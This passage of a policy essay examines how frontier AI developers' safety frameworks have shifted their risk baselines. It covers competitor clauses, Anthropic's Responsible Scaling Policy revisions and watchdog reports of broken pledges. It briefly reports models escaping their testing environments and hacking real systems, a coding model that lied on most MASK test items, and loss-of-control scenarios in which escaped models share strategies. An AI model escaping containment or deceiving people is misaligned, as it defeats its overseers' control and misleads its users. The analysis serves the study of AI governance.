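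The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, called this problem "risk creep" in its June 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. Several models may each add too little risk to cross a limit on new risk, but these small increases can compound into a significant increase. The Forum also warned that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

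Even so, the Forum did not endorse a fixed standard. It argued that such a standard could hold back the developers that followed it while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers might be unable to keep following it without industry-wide rules. The Forum's members have a commercial interest in this argument, but it has some merit. If anyone can get an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker whom a careful developer turns away may use that model instead, and the developer will have taken on the burden of its safeguards without making the world much safer.

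The Forum left the choice of baseline open. As one option, it suggested that developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry-wide baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make this workable. That would discourage any one company from falling behind the rest, but it would not stop them all from relaxing their standards together.

### Using a competitor as the baseline

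The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, examined the argument about careful developers in an October 2025 policy brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The brief counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks and found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. In practice, a developer might weaken its safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones.

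Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general but find this use of it unusual. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The closest precedent they mention is in biosecurity, where people sometimes argue that one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if several already do. Those laboratories, however, work under strict regulation.

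To justify relaxing its safeguards, a developer would have to show that a competitor's model is dangerously capable and has weaker safeguards. Both are hard to show because companies may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some of their safeguards secret. Companies also struggle to assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. A developer that overrates a competitor's model or underrates its safeguards will wrongly conclude that it can relax its own, and competitive pressure makes both mistakes more tempting.

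Even with perfect information about the competitor, the developer would have to show that its own change would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues take the case of a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon when a competitor's equally capable model already offers it. They list three conditions for the risk to stay the same:

- **Awareness:** The terrorist must know that the riskier model exists and can help. Otherwise he may try only a better-known model, and will do more damage if its developer has weakened its safeguards. Williams and colleagues call this condition questionable.
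- **Low switching costs:** He must be able to move to the riskier model easily. This is usually true, but a model that he has to run himself may demand computing power and skills he lacks, so they call this condition questionable too.
- **No complementarities:** Using both models must give him no advantage over using one. They think this unlikely, because models have different strengths and he could use each for the steps it handles best.

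The comparison works less well for accidents, which depend on how many people use the unsafe models. If one popular chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second developer that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users to harm as well. Those people would not have used the first chatbot merely because it was available, so its existence does not reduce the harm from the second.

The comparison works least well for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second model with the same chance could double the risk, and if both escaped, they might exchange code and strategies or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. A pre-AI baseline is also of little use because, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes, such scenarios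 have no baseline without language models. The marginal risk relative to a world without AI is then the whole risk, which the developer must still estimate even though the comparison was supposed to avoid this.

Comparison with competitors can also make a developer look safer because the others are more dangerous. If three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same irreversible catastrophe, the first brings the total risk to 50%, the second to 75% and the third to 87.5%. The third adds only 12.5 percentage points, a quarter of what the first added, although it is just as reckless.

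Williams and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in law. A worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable.

Safety standards could decline quickly or slowly under this approach. In what Williams and colleagues call a "race to the bottom", one developer drops its safeguards and the others soon follow to stay competitive, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all. In the "boiling frog" dynamic, each company makes small reductions that seem reasonable on their own, and nobody notices the total. People would probably notice a race to the bottom, even if they could not stop it. The slow decline is closer to Pauly's account, and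 preventing it requires someone to track the total, which no single company has much reason to do. Williams and colleagues rely on analysis and examples, and do not measure whether either decline has happened.

### How transport regulators limit the comparison

Transport regulators in Europe also compare new systems with existing ones. Under a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. This baseline also moves, but it tends towards greater safety, because once a safer system is in service, later ones have to match it. A developer that relaxes its safeguards to match a weaker competitor instead uses the least safe comparable product as its baseline.

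France applies a closely related principle, GAME ("globally at least equivalent"), to trams and metros. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the responsible state agency, explains that the reference system must normally have been in service for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. The builders of the new system must also take account of later improvements in technical standards, and matching an unsafe system is not enough to get permission to operate.

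The agency also bars builders from claiming credit for travellers who give up more dangerous journeys by road. This argument would make almost any tram look good, and allowing it would lower the safety of future trams and metros. Builders also may not offset a higher risk of derailments or fires, which can hurt many people at once, with a lower risk of accidents to individuals.

Few AI models would qualify as a reference under these rules. A competitor's model released last month has no two-year record, and if its safeguards are weak, it is the kind of reference that the French agency rejects. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains that French law allows a dedicated safety study for automated road vehicles where no comparable system exists. A similar study for a new AI model would again require estimating absolute risk, which is difficult.

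### Chosen baselines and forgotten ones

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns, in language close to Pauly's, that "shifting baselines" may let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry. But a developer that writes a post-AI baseline into its policy has chosen it openly, so the shift becomes a case of Pauly's syndrome only if people later forget the original baseline.

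Ordinary record-keeping could hide a cumulative increase in risk. If ten safety reports each give an increase of 0.5 points and name the baseline, a reader can add them up to get the total of 5 points. If each report says only that the release caused no meaningful increase in risk, the reader cannot calculate the total. Many real increases may also be smaller than the error in the estimates, so an honest assessor could reach that conclusion ten times in a row.

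The measurements also may not exist. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing downloadable models against existing tools and commercial models, but notes that most current evaluations still don't do this systematically. A safety team that joined a company after the tenth release and had only the verdicts would have little choice but to treat the risk it found as normal.

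## What the record of safety commitments shows

Safety frameworks are easier to compare over time than estimates of risk, because developers publish them and most old versions are still available. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. All three have since added conditions to their promises about what they would do if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready.

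### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Williams and colleagues found only a narrow exception for responding to competitors. In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

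Anthropic widened this exception in version 2.0, in October 2024. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and the summary at the front of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the commitment was unconditional.

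Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The new version no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The explanation is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to rule out that Anthropic changed the standard to one it could meet.

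On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026), which dropped the general promise to pause. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

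In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added two practical difficulties. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. And according to the research organisation RAND, security that could stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, giving another reason, that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting that they had them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think the company had actually made unreasonable calls.

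Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for GovAI, point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund feared that Anthropic would become more likely to release unacceptably risky models and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They still came to view the new policy more favorably, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised more openness, and partly because they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. Anthropic gave up a great deal relative to the 2023 text, but little relative to what Williams and Freund expected of it, since they had never thought it likely to pause.

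Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could dramatically accelerate research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors can make such a case and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. In other cases, the company "would strongly consider pausing".

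The July revision also settled a question about the baseline for one threshold, which concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. If AI tools kept progress steady by offsetting a slowdown in everything else, progress would be much faster than without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend might just continue. The choice is reasonable for that purpose, but it means AI's contribution to research could become very large without crossing the threshold.

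Anthropic has since paused without a binding promise to do so. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next-generation model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for catching misuse were not good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, though it says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The delay shows that a leading company can afford some restraint on its own, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But Anthropic set the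 timing of the pause and can decide when to end it.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, which had none in its first version, from December 2023. OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were in 2024, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

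The same framework contains a fixed baseline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. The comparison still listed the framework's second version as OpenAI's policy in December 2025. A model's measured danger therefore doesn't shrink as competitors improve, although OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires.

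Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, had no competitor clause either. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but Williams and colleagues found the idea elsewhere in the new version. Google DeepMind could still lower its security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection, and it said some safeguards were much less valuable to society unless all relevant developers used them. Someone who looked only for the deleted sentence would overestimate how far the company had reversed its position.

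### Pledges and practice

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The index lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks generally.

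The institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. One of them, the French developer Mistral, objected that the index penalises open models, whose customers choose their own safety controls. That objection is relevant to Mistral's failing grade but hardly to the pause pledges, because the four companies that made them all answered the survey and published their policies. But the word "dropped" fits Anthropic better than the others. METR's December 2025 comparison still listed all four among the companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment.

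A company can also keep a rule on paper and depart from it in practice. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks such cases, and Gallagher describes several:

- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project holds that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It has no robust test for that ability.
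- **Google** released an update to its Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026 that scored 84.6% on the second ARC-AGI test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the Midas Project suspects was the real underlying model.
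- **xAI** said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding.

The xAI case is the clearest because the company had set a numerical limit and exceeded it within days. OpenAI's case depends on how one sentence is interpreted, and Google's depends on a suspicion about which model it was running. These examples come from a watchdog that looks for violations, so they cannot show how often companies keep their promises.

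### Where standards have risen

Over the same period, developers took on new obligations. Only Anthropic had a safety framework in September 2023; METR counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. The frameworks are often thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so most could improve considerably by adopting what others already do.

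Some safeguards in use have become stronger. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that block dangerous chemical and biological content. In version 3.0 it committed to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. It also began publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its public models and some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the report.

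Anthropic now publishes safety goals with deadlines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to match the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's public bug bounty programme. However, the goals are not binding, and Anthropic assesses its own progress.

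Governments have made some voluntary practices compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for signatories to define measurable levels of risk. But companies still write most of the content of their frameworks. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a separate compliance document that Gallagher considers much weaker than its voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. Anthropic says it wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the worst risks and meet legal duties elsewhere. The laws require a minimum level of transparency, but they do little to stop a company from weakening its own commitments.

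### Competition, normalization or forgetting

The overall record fits companies openly revising their commitments under competition better than it fits a general decline. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its promise to build more demanding ones. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic and two of its main rivals all added provisions about competitors to their frameworks. Anthropic also cited competition as its reason for dropping the promise, although a company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise for any other reason could say the same.

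Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. They caution that a company may drop a commitment after learning that it was badly designed, or may change its public text without changing its internal practice. Unless companies list their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot tell these cases from a lowering of standards.

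Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when an organisation comes to accept breaches of its own rules because no disaster has followed. She used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven people in January 1986. From 1981, engineers at NASA and its contractor found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying, and each safe return made further damage easier to accept. A seal failed when Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning. In Vaughan's account, the engineers mostly followed official procedures, so they could depart from the original standard without forgetting it or deciding to violate it.

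*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) summarises an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who sees the same process in companies that build AI products. These companies let language models take consequential actions, although the models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has planted instructions of their own. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or drop human oversight and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Rehberger writes about everyday product decisions and offers no history of a single company's decisions comparable to Vaughan's study of NASA.

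The closest match among the safety frameworks is an October 2024 review on Anthropic's policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed its tests in one area to establish the required safety margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In its new policy, it doubled the testing interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with rougher estimates. Vaughan's theory would predict this loosening of the rules after a seemingly harmless breach. But Anthropic disclosed the lapses, argued that rushing tests made them worse, and began to track the missing techniques.

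The Midas Project's cases show departures from policy, but they don't establish normalization. That would require evidence of the same departure recurring with less argument each time, for instance if OpenAI released one model after another with a "High" cybersecurity rating and cited GPT-5.3-Codex as the precedent. Near misses offer another test. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026 models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, escaped their testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. If companies treated such incidents as NASA treated its damaged seals, they would carry on as before. Anthropic instead tightened its controls and delayed a model, although Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

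Simple forgetting is the explanation that fits the public record least well. Anthropic keeps its old policies online with a log of changes, and its critics use them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the company broke promises many people had relied on. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its retreat from the pause commitment. Nolan reports that in November a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

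People who remember Anthropic's old promise disagree about what it was. In version 3.0, Anthropic described its previous policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did, although that policy had a clause about what other developers did. Williams and Freund correctly say the commitment was always conditional, but the condition changed from a global emergency in 2023 to a competitor with weaker safeguards by late 2024. Someone who takes the 2024 clause as the starting point will underestimate how far the company has moved since 2023.

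Anthropic's new reports could encourage this kind of mistake. Each must discuss noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report, so a reader of the latest one would learn what changed in the last few months but not necessarily how much has changed since 2023. The reports also assess absolute risk, which should help as long as the company's idea of an acceptable level stays the same.

Staff turnover and new users could still produce generational amnesia. Anthropic is growing quickly, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. New employees may know the current policy well but have no reason to read the 2023 version, and most new customers will have read neither. No published study appears to have tested this. A researcher could ask employees who joined in different years what the company originally promised, then compare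 their answers with the archived text, as Jones and colleagues compared people's accounts of British birds with national counts.
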